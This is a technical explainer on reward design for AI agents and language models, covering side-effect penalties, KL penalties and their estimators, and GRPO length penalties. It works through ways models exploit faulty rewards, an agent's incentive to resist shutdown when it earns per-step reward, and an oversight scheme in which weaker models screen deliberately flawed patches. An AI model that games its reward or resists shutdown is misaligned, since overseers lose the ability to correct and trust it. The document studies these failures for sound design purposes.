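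Rollouts do not solve the problem completely. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs a penalty for opening the door. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

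An absolute difference reverses the incentive. Suppose β = 10 and losing the vase gives d = 0.2. Opening the door adds a penalty of 2. Closing it prevents what would now happen by default, which is another deviation of 0.2 and adds a further penalty of 2. The agent's total penalty is 4 if it protects the vase and 2 if it lets the vase break.

Doing nothing may also be a dangerous default. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The 2018 paper points out that a driving agent would then incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A penalty based on absolute difference would also penalize steering, because steering preserves options that the crash would have destroyed.

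### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline that starts with the episode, because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. It also derives the penalty from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, so the agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

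β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the best return on that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the episode ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. This reward is never negative, and such rewards can give an agent an incentive to prolong an episode. The factor D removes that incentive because the discounted weights (1 − γ), γ(1 − γ), γ²(1 − γ) and so on, plus the final γᴺ, sum to 1 however long the episode lasts.

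In this basic form the reward is close to a signed difference, because it rewards the agent for available options whether or not they would have existed anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that it causes interference in a world with two states. The world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it, and each state is required by a different possible future task. Preventing the move keeps both tasks achievable, and with γ = 0.99 it yields more reward unless the task that needs the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

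To fix this, they cap the reward for each future task at what the agent could have achieved from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, the reward for a task becomes the smaller of V(s) and V(s′), and the shortfall from V(s′) is max(V(s′) − V(s), 0). This is the truncated difference again, and they note that the capped reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They prove that with the cap, an agent with no task can never gain by departing from the baseline. Given the equivalence with relative reachability, the capped reward should share the truncated penalty's blind spot for the off-switch, though the 2020 experiments did not test this.

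In a new version of the sushi world, interference required a longer route to the goal. The agent with the uncapped reward took that route in every episode, and the agent with the cap never did. When a small neural network estimated the future-task values, the cap reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. Agents using the network were less reliable at avoiding other side effects. In a world with three boxes to avoid, they still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

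The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when they would knock it over, but it should not itself break the vase in the other 90% of cases. This requires comparing the agent's effects with what this particular person was about to do, which we can replay in a simulator but not in the real world.

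### Some offsetting is desirable

Closing the door is a form of offsetting because it undoes an effect of the agent's earlier action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that a good penalty must allow this but prevent the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. The open door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas the intact vase was the purpose of the rescue. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction, since the one measured from the start of the episode encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise one encourages neither.

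The 2020 paper suggests using the task reward to make the distinction. The agent would earn a reward on every step that ends with the vase intact, instead of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. With a reward of 3 per step and the earlier penalty of 2, keeping the vase for 20 steps returns 20, while putting it back returns only 4.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks also have no distinct completed state to reward. Because the agent keeps receiving reward after the work is done, it also has a reason to resist being switched off. In the example, each additional step is worth 1 to the agent, so it would lose 10 if it were shut down after step 10.

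One proposal is to use a causal graph of the environment to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The penalty would discourage the agent from undoing those consequences and leave it free to undo everything else. The proposal was presented without tests, and it requires both a causal graph and a task with a definite goal.

Their paper also describes a harm that no choice of baseline removes. An agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes make the same amount of product, but one releases 1 kilogram of a toxic substance and the other releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. The toxic process has the higher return by 4β, so increasing the penalty's weight β widens its advantage. The penalty measures the size of the change but not whether it is bad. For the same reason, it would discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide even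 if capture cost nothing.

The designer also can't rely on Turner and colleagues' suggestion to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the vase example with the inaction baseline, no good weight exists. As β falls from 100 to 30, the agent goes from ignoring the vase to rescuing it and then letting it break.

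### Impact penalties since 2025

Recent methods have kept many of these design choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and aims to penalize only negative effects. Such a penalty would have the off-switch problem wherever avoiding shutdown raises the values it compares. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that future-task rewards and attainable utility protect the agent's own options. A person's options may be quite different, so an agent that can still do everything it could before may have blocked something only the person wanted to do.

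Researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' side effects in evaluations or prevented them with run-time guards, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *POLAR* (2026), for example, scores how reversible each tool call is before the agent makes it and blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Such a guard adds nothing to the agent's return, so it can't reward offsetting.

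*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty. Its agents could grant each other favors, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favors reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount, so part of the gain in safety came from granting fewer favors. Feedback on which earlier actions had caused errors helped agents keep granting favors in safer ways.

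The closest descendant of attainable utility for language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A strong model proposes several actions, each with a utility score U, and weaker models score the same actions as overseers. The system then picks the action with the highest

U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a human. Because the difference is absolute, an action that every overseer rates above the baseline costs as much as one that they rate equally far below it.

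During use, the algorithm updates the weight λ after each action by adding η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η is a step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate eventually falls to α or below if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

The general algorithm, however, allows λ to fall below zero. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.015. Starting from zero, a hundred harmless actions in a row would bring λ to −1.5. The penalty term is then positive, and the system favors the actions that the overseers score most differently from the safe one. Each violation raises λ by 0.285, so six in a row would be needed to make λ positive again. The proof still holds because it limits only the average violation rate, which the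 harmless actions have lowered enough to allow some violations.

In their coding experiment, Overman and Bayati kept λ from going below zero. Some of the strong model's proposed patches contained deliberate flaws. With a target of 5%, the system solved 14.3% of tasks and accepted a flawed patch on 5.0%. Without a penalty, it solved 29.0% but accepted a flawed patch on 55.0%. The baseline action alone solved 12.0%.

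## The KL penalty in language-model training

The KL penalty in language-model training compares the model with a reference model, usually a copy from before training, much as a side-effect penalty compares the world with a baseline state. It lowers the reward as the two models drift apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures this drift, is never negative, but training code has to estimate it from samples. The estimate can be negative, which adds to the reward. Some estimation methods never give a negative value but can still push the model away from the reference.

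### Why a learned reward needs a penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then trained on the reward

R = r − β log(π/π_ref),

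where r is the reward model's score, and π and π_ref are the probabilities of the sampled continuation under the model in training and under the reference model. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own continuations is the KL divergence, written KL(π, π_ref). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from text close to the original GPT-2's, so its scores are unreliable for very different text. The penalty also keeps the output varied. Finally, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained on a sentiment score produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

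The best policy under this reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model assigns equal probability to two continuations, but one scores 2 points higher. The trained model should then produce the higher-scoring one about 55 (e⁴) times as often as the other.

In the sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats, which still lets the model differ greatly from the reference. For example, a model would have a divergence of about 10 nats if it wrote only the kind of text that the reference produces once in 22,000 attempts, and kept the reference's relative probabilities within that kind of text.

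### The GPT-2 sign error

A code change during Ziegler and colleagues' work reversed the sign of the reward. They say that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model learned to write the most negative text it could while still producing natural language.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive. With the reward reversed, such text scored highest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish.

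The published accounts describe the bug only in words, so the following algebra is a reconstruction. Write K for log(π/π_ref), so that the intended reward is r − βK. If the first sign error negated this whole expression, the reward became

−(r − βK) = −r + βK.

This pays the model for drifting. The best policy would be to repeat a single response that combines a low score with a tiny probability under the reference, which would probably be gibberish. A second error in the sign of the KL term turns the reward into

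−r − βK.

The KL penalty has its intended sign again, and only the score is reversed. The best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(−r/β), so the 55-to-1 preference now favors the lower-scoring continuation instead of the higher-scoring one. The penalty kept the text fluent, and the reversed score determined its content.

The first error probably affected the combined reward rather than r alone. If it had reversed only r, the penalty would still have been correct until the second error turned it into a reward for drift. That would have produced gibberish, which doesn't match the reported outcome.

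Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production. With it, a labeler who saw the explicit continuations could have stopped the training run.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs usually estimate it from sampled responses, as Lambert describes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback. The model being trained samples a response, and both it and the reference model compute a log-probability for each token. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's at each token and adding up the differences gives log(π/π_ref) for the whole response.

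The difference in log-probability for a single token can be negative. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the model and 0.4 under the reference, the difference is log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty term then adds 0.069 to the reward. Even the average over a batch of responses can be negative by chance (*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*).

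Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, are possible.

| Token | Probability under the model | Probability under the reference | Penalty term at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.069 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.029 |

If the model generates the tokens itself, A appears 20% of the time and the average penalty term is 0.2 × 0.069 − 0.8 × 0.029 = −0.009. The model therefore loses reward on average for differing from the reference. The positive value on A is above this average, so the learning algorithm makes A more likely, which moves the model back toward the reference, as the penalty is meant to do.

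The average can change sign if the tokens come from somewhere else. If A and B each appear half the time, the average penalty term is +0.020. In general, if the tokens come from a distribution μ, the average of log(π/π_ref) is

KL(μ, π_ref) − KL(μ, π).

When μ is the model itself, the second divergence is zero and the first can't be negative, so the estimate can't be negative either. For any other μ, the estimate turns negative once the model is further from μ than the reference is. The penalty then rewards the model for giving low probability to the text the program is generating.

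### Three ways to break the sampling assumption

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes how this happens in TRL, the company's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. It warns that it may be much easier for a model to drive the estimated divergence below zero than to learn the task. It lists top-k sampling and forced minimum lengths as causes. A version of the same text quoted in a forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, adds unmasked padding. Neither reports measurements from a training run, but simple arithmetic shows how large the incentives can be.

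Top-k sampling draws only from the model's k most likely tokens. Suppose k = 2 and the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each. The model can lower both to 0.05 and spread the other 0.9 evenly over a hundred other tokens. The sampler still picks each of the two tokens half the time, so the text looks the same, but at β = 0.1 the KL penalty now adds 0.1 × log(0.4/0.05) = 0.21 to the reward for each token.

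A forced minimum length blocks the token that ends a response until the response is long enough. Suppose the minimum is 50 tokens, and at every step the model puts 99% of its probability on the end token and divides the remaining 1% among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference gives the end token almost no probability, every token the sampler can choose has about a hundredth of its reference probability. The penalty term then adds β log 100, or about 4.6β, to the reward for each token. With β = 0.1, this is 0.46 per token and 23 over 50 tokens.

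Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's text. On that scale, a gain of 23 would far exceed anything the model could get by writing better. The gain also has no natural limit, because putting 99.99% of the probability on the end token doubles it.

With ordinary sampling, the same model would lose reward. It would choose the end token 99% of the time, and if the reference gives that token a probability of 0.1%, each such choice would incur a penalty of 0.69, making the average penalty 0.68 per draw. The forced minimum length excludes these penalized draws, so only the rare ones that earn a reward remain.

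The two versions of Hugging Face's text describe this case in opposite ways. On the FAQ page, the model assigns a very low probability to the end token and high probabilities to the others, which would produce a small penalty. In the forum thread's version, the end token gets the high probability, which makes the estimate negative.

Padding causes a similar problem. Programs generate responses in batches and add padding tokens to the finished ones until the longest is complete. If the code doesn't exclude these tokens from the KL sum, the model can increase its reward by giving them a low probability. If each has a tenth of its reference probability, 80 padding tokens add 80 × 0.1 × log 10 = 18.4 to the reward. Shorter responses receive more padding, so the bug also rewards the model for stopping early.

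Hugging Face recommends sampling from the model's full distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k or similar cutoff. In principle, a program could keep these restrictions and rescale both models' probabilities over the tokens the sampler allows. The average would then be the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions, so it couldn't be negative.

Even plain sampling may not match the model exactly. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, many systems generate text with a faster program than the one used for training. The two programs can give significantly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters.

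Adjusting β automatically doesn't solve the problem. The controller in the GPT-2 work lowers β by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence is below its target. It would respond to a negative estimate as if the model were staying very close to the reference. After 100 updates at the full 2%, β would be about 13% of its original value. Each token would then get a smaller reward from the negative penalty, but the penalty for real drift would shrink by the same proportion.

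### Estimators that cannot go negative

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes alternatives to the plain log ratio. Researchers now call the three common estimators k1, k2 and k3. These estimators give the following values for tokens A and B, where δ = π_ref/π.

| Estimator | Formula | A | B | Average under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log δ | −0.693 | 0.288 | 0.092 |
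| k2 | ½(log δ)² | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| k3 | δ − 1 − log δ | 0.307 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

The true divergence is 0.092, while k2 averages 0.081. Schulman recommended k2 as a good approximation despite this bias. The third estimator, k3, is k1 plus the term δ − 1. This term averages zero when the tokens come from the model, so k3 has the correct average, and it usually varies less from sample to sample than k1. k3 is never negative because log δ never exceeds δ − 1.

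In the forced-minimum example, δ is about 100 for every token the sampler can choose. At β = 0.1, k3 would penalize the model by about 9.4 per token instead of rewarding it by 0.46, which would close the loophole. But the number would no longer measure the divergence. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 remains non-negative on tokens from another source but estimates neither KL(π, π_ref) nor KL(π_ref, π).

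### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce it. The divergence is an average over sampled tokens, so changing the parameters changes both the value that the estimator assigns to each token and how often each token appears. A correct gradient accounts for both effects.

Designers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as in the GPT-2 work. The algorithm then treats each value as fixed and only changes how often the tokens appear. Designers can also add the estimate to the loss, where the software differentiates the values but ignores changes in token frequency. Each placement captures one of these two effects, and the estimator determines whether the result is correct.

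The next table shows how each combination changes the log-odds of token A, per unit of β and learning rate. The model uses A too rarely, so the change should be positive.

| Estimator and placement | Change in A's log-odds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | +0.157 | correct |
| k2 in the loss | +0.157 | correct |
| k3 in the loss | +0.200 | toward the reference, but the wrong size |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | none on average |
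| k3 in the reward | −0.043 | away from the reference |

The value of k2 is biased, but its gradient is correct because differentiating ½(log δ)² gives the same expression as using k1 in the reward. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved this equivalence for responses sampled from the current model.

Their proof treats a whole response as one action, but most programs apply the loss token by token. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this leaves out part of the gradient. An early token affects which tokens follow and therefore how far the two models differ later in the response.

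### Noise instead of a penalty: k1 in the loss

With k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient because its log-probability doesn't depend on the trained model's parameters. The remaining gradient pushes down the probability of every sampled token, whether or not the reference model favors it. Since probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only random noise.

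Tang and Munos tested this on a simple problem with 100 possible outputs. They started the model away from the reference and made reducing the divergence the algorithm's only objective. The divergence grew, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random.

Liu and colleagues trained a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, using k1 in the loss with β = 0.5. Over 200 steps, its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a model with no KL penalty.

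The noise can also destabilize training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports training two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on math problems with the penalty weight β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at 0.3 and 1 for Qwen and at every weight except 0.1 for Llama. When the algorithm made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every weight.

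### A flip in the update: k3 in the reward

With k3 in the reward, the penalty term is negative for both tokens in the example. At β = 0.1, it is −0.031 for A and −0.004 for B. The algorithm subtracts the average, −0.009, which leaves A with an advantage of −0.022 and B with an advantage of +0.005. The update therefore makes B more likely, although the model already uses B too often. A check for positive penalty terms would miss this flip because the sign changes only after the average is subtracted.

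The algebra shows how far this can go. For a single token, k3 in the reward gives the gradient of

KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π_ref, π).

The algorithm minimizes this difference, which it can do by increasing the second divergence. As A's probability approaches zero, KL(π, π_ref) levels off at 0.51 while KL(π_ref, π) grows without limit. The difference therefore keeps falling, and the algorithm pushes A's probability toward zero. The result depends on the starting point. If the model used A 50% of the time, the update would move it back toward 40%.

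*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every weight, for both Qwen and Llama, and attributes this to the gradient's bias and high variance. The single-token algebra suggests a more specific cause, but the experiments did not isolate it.

### A different penalty: k3 in the loss

GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, normally uses k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's designers chose k3 for how well it estimates the divergence and overlooked its gradient. The average gradient of k3 is that of KL(π_ref, π) instead of KL(π, π_ref). Both divergences are zero only when the two models agree, so the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference.

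The pull toward the reference model comes from the extra term in k3, included only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying the term by a number λ. The estimate has the correct average for every λ, but the strength of the penalty in the loss is proportional to λ, so there is no penalty when λ = 0. By the same formula, a negative λ would push the model away from the reference, even though the logged divergence would still be correct on average.

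The two divergences also give different weights to large gaps in probability. If the model gives a token 100 times its reference probability, the correct gradient pushes that token down with a weight of log 100, or 4.6, but k3 in the loss pushes it down with a weight of only 0.99. If the model gives a token a hundredth of its reference probability, the correct gradient pushes it up with a weight of 4.6, and k3 uses a weight of 99. Liu and colleagues warn that k3 restrains overused tokens too weakly, especially late in training, and can cause very large updates for underused ones.

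How much this matters seems to depend on how far the model moves from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar rewards at the same divergence. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large divergence. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that also accounted for later tokens reduced it faster.

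*A Comedy of Estimators* also found that, in math training, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss, although training with k3 in the loss was stable. The table shows the average relative improvement at β = 0.05.

| Model | Math tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result with Llama. The penalty here was at least 50 times stronger, so its exact form had more influence, and the comparison used test accuracy rather than reward at a given divergence. Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss and found that k2 kept their math model closer to the reference, with less variation in reward.

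Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. In a further test with Qwen in *A Comedy of Estimators*, k3 in both places outperformed k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both also gave the best results on the science questions, although using it only in the reward had caused training to collapse.

### How current recipes treat the penalty

Most systems that learn from human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's textbook. Training on problems with checkable answers has less need for the penalty, because a program that verifies a math answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. In Hugging Face's settings for reproducing published recipes, β is 0.001 for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and zero for the GRPO variants DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO.

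A small β reduces the gain from a faulty estimate but doesn't always make it negligible. At β = 0.001, the model in the forced-minimum example would gain 0.23 over 50 tokens instead of 23. That is still nearly a quarter of the reward for a correct answer, if that reward is 1. Setting β = 0 removes the incentive entirely. Lite PPO, one of the recipes, does this, so it can restrict the sampler with top-k without rewarding the model for the faulty estimate.

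Several recent recipes for models that use tools have also dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final version.

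*A Comedy of Estimators* found that a KL penalty helped when the model that generated the responses was up to ten updates behind the model in training. Training was unstable without the penalty, but with β = 0.005, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss helped stabilize it. The paper also cites other work showing that periodically replacing the reference with a newer copy of the model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

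Lambert argues that for agents, drift from the starting model now matters less than the mismatch between the model that generates the text and the one in training. In TMax, instability increased after 10 assistant turns and was absent below 5. Newer methods address the mismatch by ignoring tokens whose probabilities under the two models differ too much. This protects the whole update, including the part that comes from the task reward.

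Developers who keep the penalty can also correct its gradient. DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies k3 in the loss by π/π_old, where π is the token's probability under the model being trained and π_old is its probability under the model that generated it. When the two models are identical, this ratio equals 1 and the logged value doesn't change. But the ratio still has a gradient, which adds the missing effect of changes in how often each token is sampled. This gives the correct gradient for each token's own divergence, though not for its effect on later tokens. Hugging Face's TRL applies the correction by default, but it has no effect unless the user sets β above zero.

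## Length penalties, step scores and comparison within a group

The k3 penalty in the reward pushed the model away from its reference only after the algorithm subtracted an average. GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward, so other penalties can change sign in the same way. In training reasoning models, length penalties can also favor quick wrong answers, and scores for individual reasoning steps can reward padding.

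### When every response breaks the rule

As a formula, GRPO's advantage for response i in a group is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose four responses all break a rule and receive penalties of −1, −2, −3 and −4. Subtracting the mean, −2.5, gives advantages of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 1.12, changes their sizes but not their signs, so the algorithm reinforces the first two violations.

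The next table shows what happens to the −1 violation in other groups, again before the division.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Advantage of a −1 violation | Advantage of a clean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | −2.5 | +1.5 | none sampled |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | none sampled |

The first three rows show a useful progression in which the model first learns to prefer mild violations to severe ones. Once mild violations are the norm, a single clean response turns their advantage negative. In the last row, every response commits the same mild violation, so the penalty has no effect. If 1% of a model's responses are clean, about 92% of groups of eight contain no clean response.

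As with the speeding robot, reinforcing the less bad response can be a step toward compliance. It doesn't help when the mild violation doesn't lead toward compliance, or when the grades are unreliable. Garg and colleagues give the example of a language model that grades answers to questions with a definite solution. If it gives −1 to a persuasive wrong answer and −4 to a clumsy one, training on a group of wrong answers reinforces persuasiveness.

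A penalty can flip sign only if it is graded, so that some failures score lower than others. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that with pass-or-fail rewards, every failed response gets the same negative advantage whenever the group contains a success. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a math question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the two wrong ones fall below the mean of 0.5.

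Garg and colleagues argue that a failed response should never receive a positive advantage. A designer could enforce this by comparing each response's reward with zero, instead of the group mean, whenever that mean is negative. The model would then become less likely to produce any of the four violations and more likely to produce responses it had not sampled, whether or not they comply.

In theory, this choice matters less than it might seem from the signs, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the response affects only the noise in the update, not its expected value. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this on science questions with rewards of 0 and 1. Comparing responses with 0 reinforces only the correct ones, while comparing them with 1 suppresses only the wrong ones. Both versions reached about the same accuracy as comparing with the group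 mean, although the paper cites other work in which the suppressing version did better.

The equivalence holds only on average over many samples. When groups are small and clean responses are rare, training may settle on a mild violation before the model has produced a clean response. Normalizing penalties separately, as *RLVP* does, doesn't prevent the flip, because subtracting a mean within the penalty channel can still change a penalty's sign.

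### Long wrong answers cost less per token

The original GRPO loss also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so each token has a weight of +1/length in a correct answer and −1/length in a wrong one.

| Response | 100 tokens long | 1,000 tokens long |
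|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

The sign doesn't flip here, and every wrong answer is still discouraged. But the update treats each response as if its score were its advantage divided by its length. A long wrong answer might therefore score −0.001 and a short one −0.01, which favors longer wrong answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer during training. They argue that the loss function may account for part of this growth, which many researchers had interpreted as a sign of developing reasoning ability.

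Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by response length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

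Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had leveled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and Liu and colleagues report that reasoning performance was maintained. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence from a simpler fine-tuning method, which led to longer outputs when the training data included both correct and incorrect responses than when it included only correct ones.

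The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the published PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that by September 2025, the default loss in common packages such as TRL differed from the original GRPO loss.

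Dropping the division by the standard deviation also gives the designer back some control over penalties. In the earlier group of five runs, where four earned 0 and one earned −P, the violation's standardized score was −2 regardless of P. Without the division, the score is −0.8P, so raising the penalty from 10 to 80 makes the update eight times as strong.

### Length penalties that favor quick wrong answers

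The simplest way to encourage shorter responses is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtract λ for each token. With λ = 0.001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a wrong answer of 10 tokens earns −0.01. A short guess therefore has the higher return even when it is wrong, as crashing did in the thirty-step example.

A wrong guess earns more reward than a correct answer whenever the correct answer takes more than 1/λ extra tokens, so the penalty discourages reasoning on hard problems first. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large λ may cause a model to collapse into short, incorrect outputs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar pattern with GRPO, in which accuracy falls abruptly as responses shorten, often early in training.

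In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), penalizing length during reinforcement learning from human feedback often kept the reward from rising. The models' responses still ended up longer than before reinforcement learning.

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, measure length relative to the other responses in the group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The reward λ runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ on top of its task reward, and an incorrect one receives min(0, λ). *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the same formula.

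The clamp keeps the term from flipping sign and rewarding wrong answers. Without it, the shortest response in a group would earn 0.5 even if it was wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1 and λ has full weight, the longest response would earn the same 0.5 for a correct answer.

But Kimi k1.5 also subtracts the group mean, and this can undo the clamp. Take a group of four wrong answers.

| Length in tokens | λ | Reward after the clamp | Reward minus group mean |
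|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 400 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 800 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.31 |

The two shortest wrong answers score above the mean, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. The same can happen in a group that contains a correct answer. If the correct answer and two wrong ones each take 1,000 tokens and a third wrong one takes 200, the rewards are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The mean is −0.125, so the short wrong answer is above it.

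The effect would be stronger under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so +0.19 becomes +0.90. Giving the length reward a smaller weight wouldn't help in an all-wrong group, because the division would scale the differences back up. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses GRPO with a length reward based on Kimi's as a comparison method, so the combination was still in use in mid-2026. These flips follow from the formulas, but their effect on a trained model would depend on how often most of a group is wrong.

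A safer design gives wrong answers no length term. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model trained this way. All four rewards in the table would then be 0, so the model would learn nothing about length from that group. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the wrong ones would also fall below the mean, as long as correct answers always keep a positive total reward. The drawback is that wrong answers are not penalized for being long.

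Limiting an extra term so that it can't change the sign of the task reward offers less protection when answers are compared within a group. *CDE* (2025) caps its exploration bonus at a fraction of the correctness reward, so a wrong answer worth −1 might rise to −0.5 but never above zero. But in a group with one answer at −0.5 and one at −1, the first is still above the mean.

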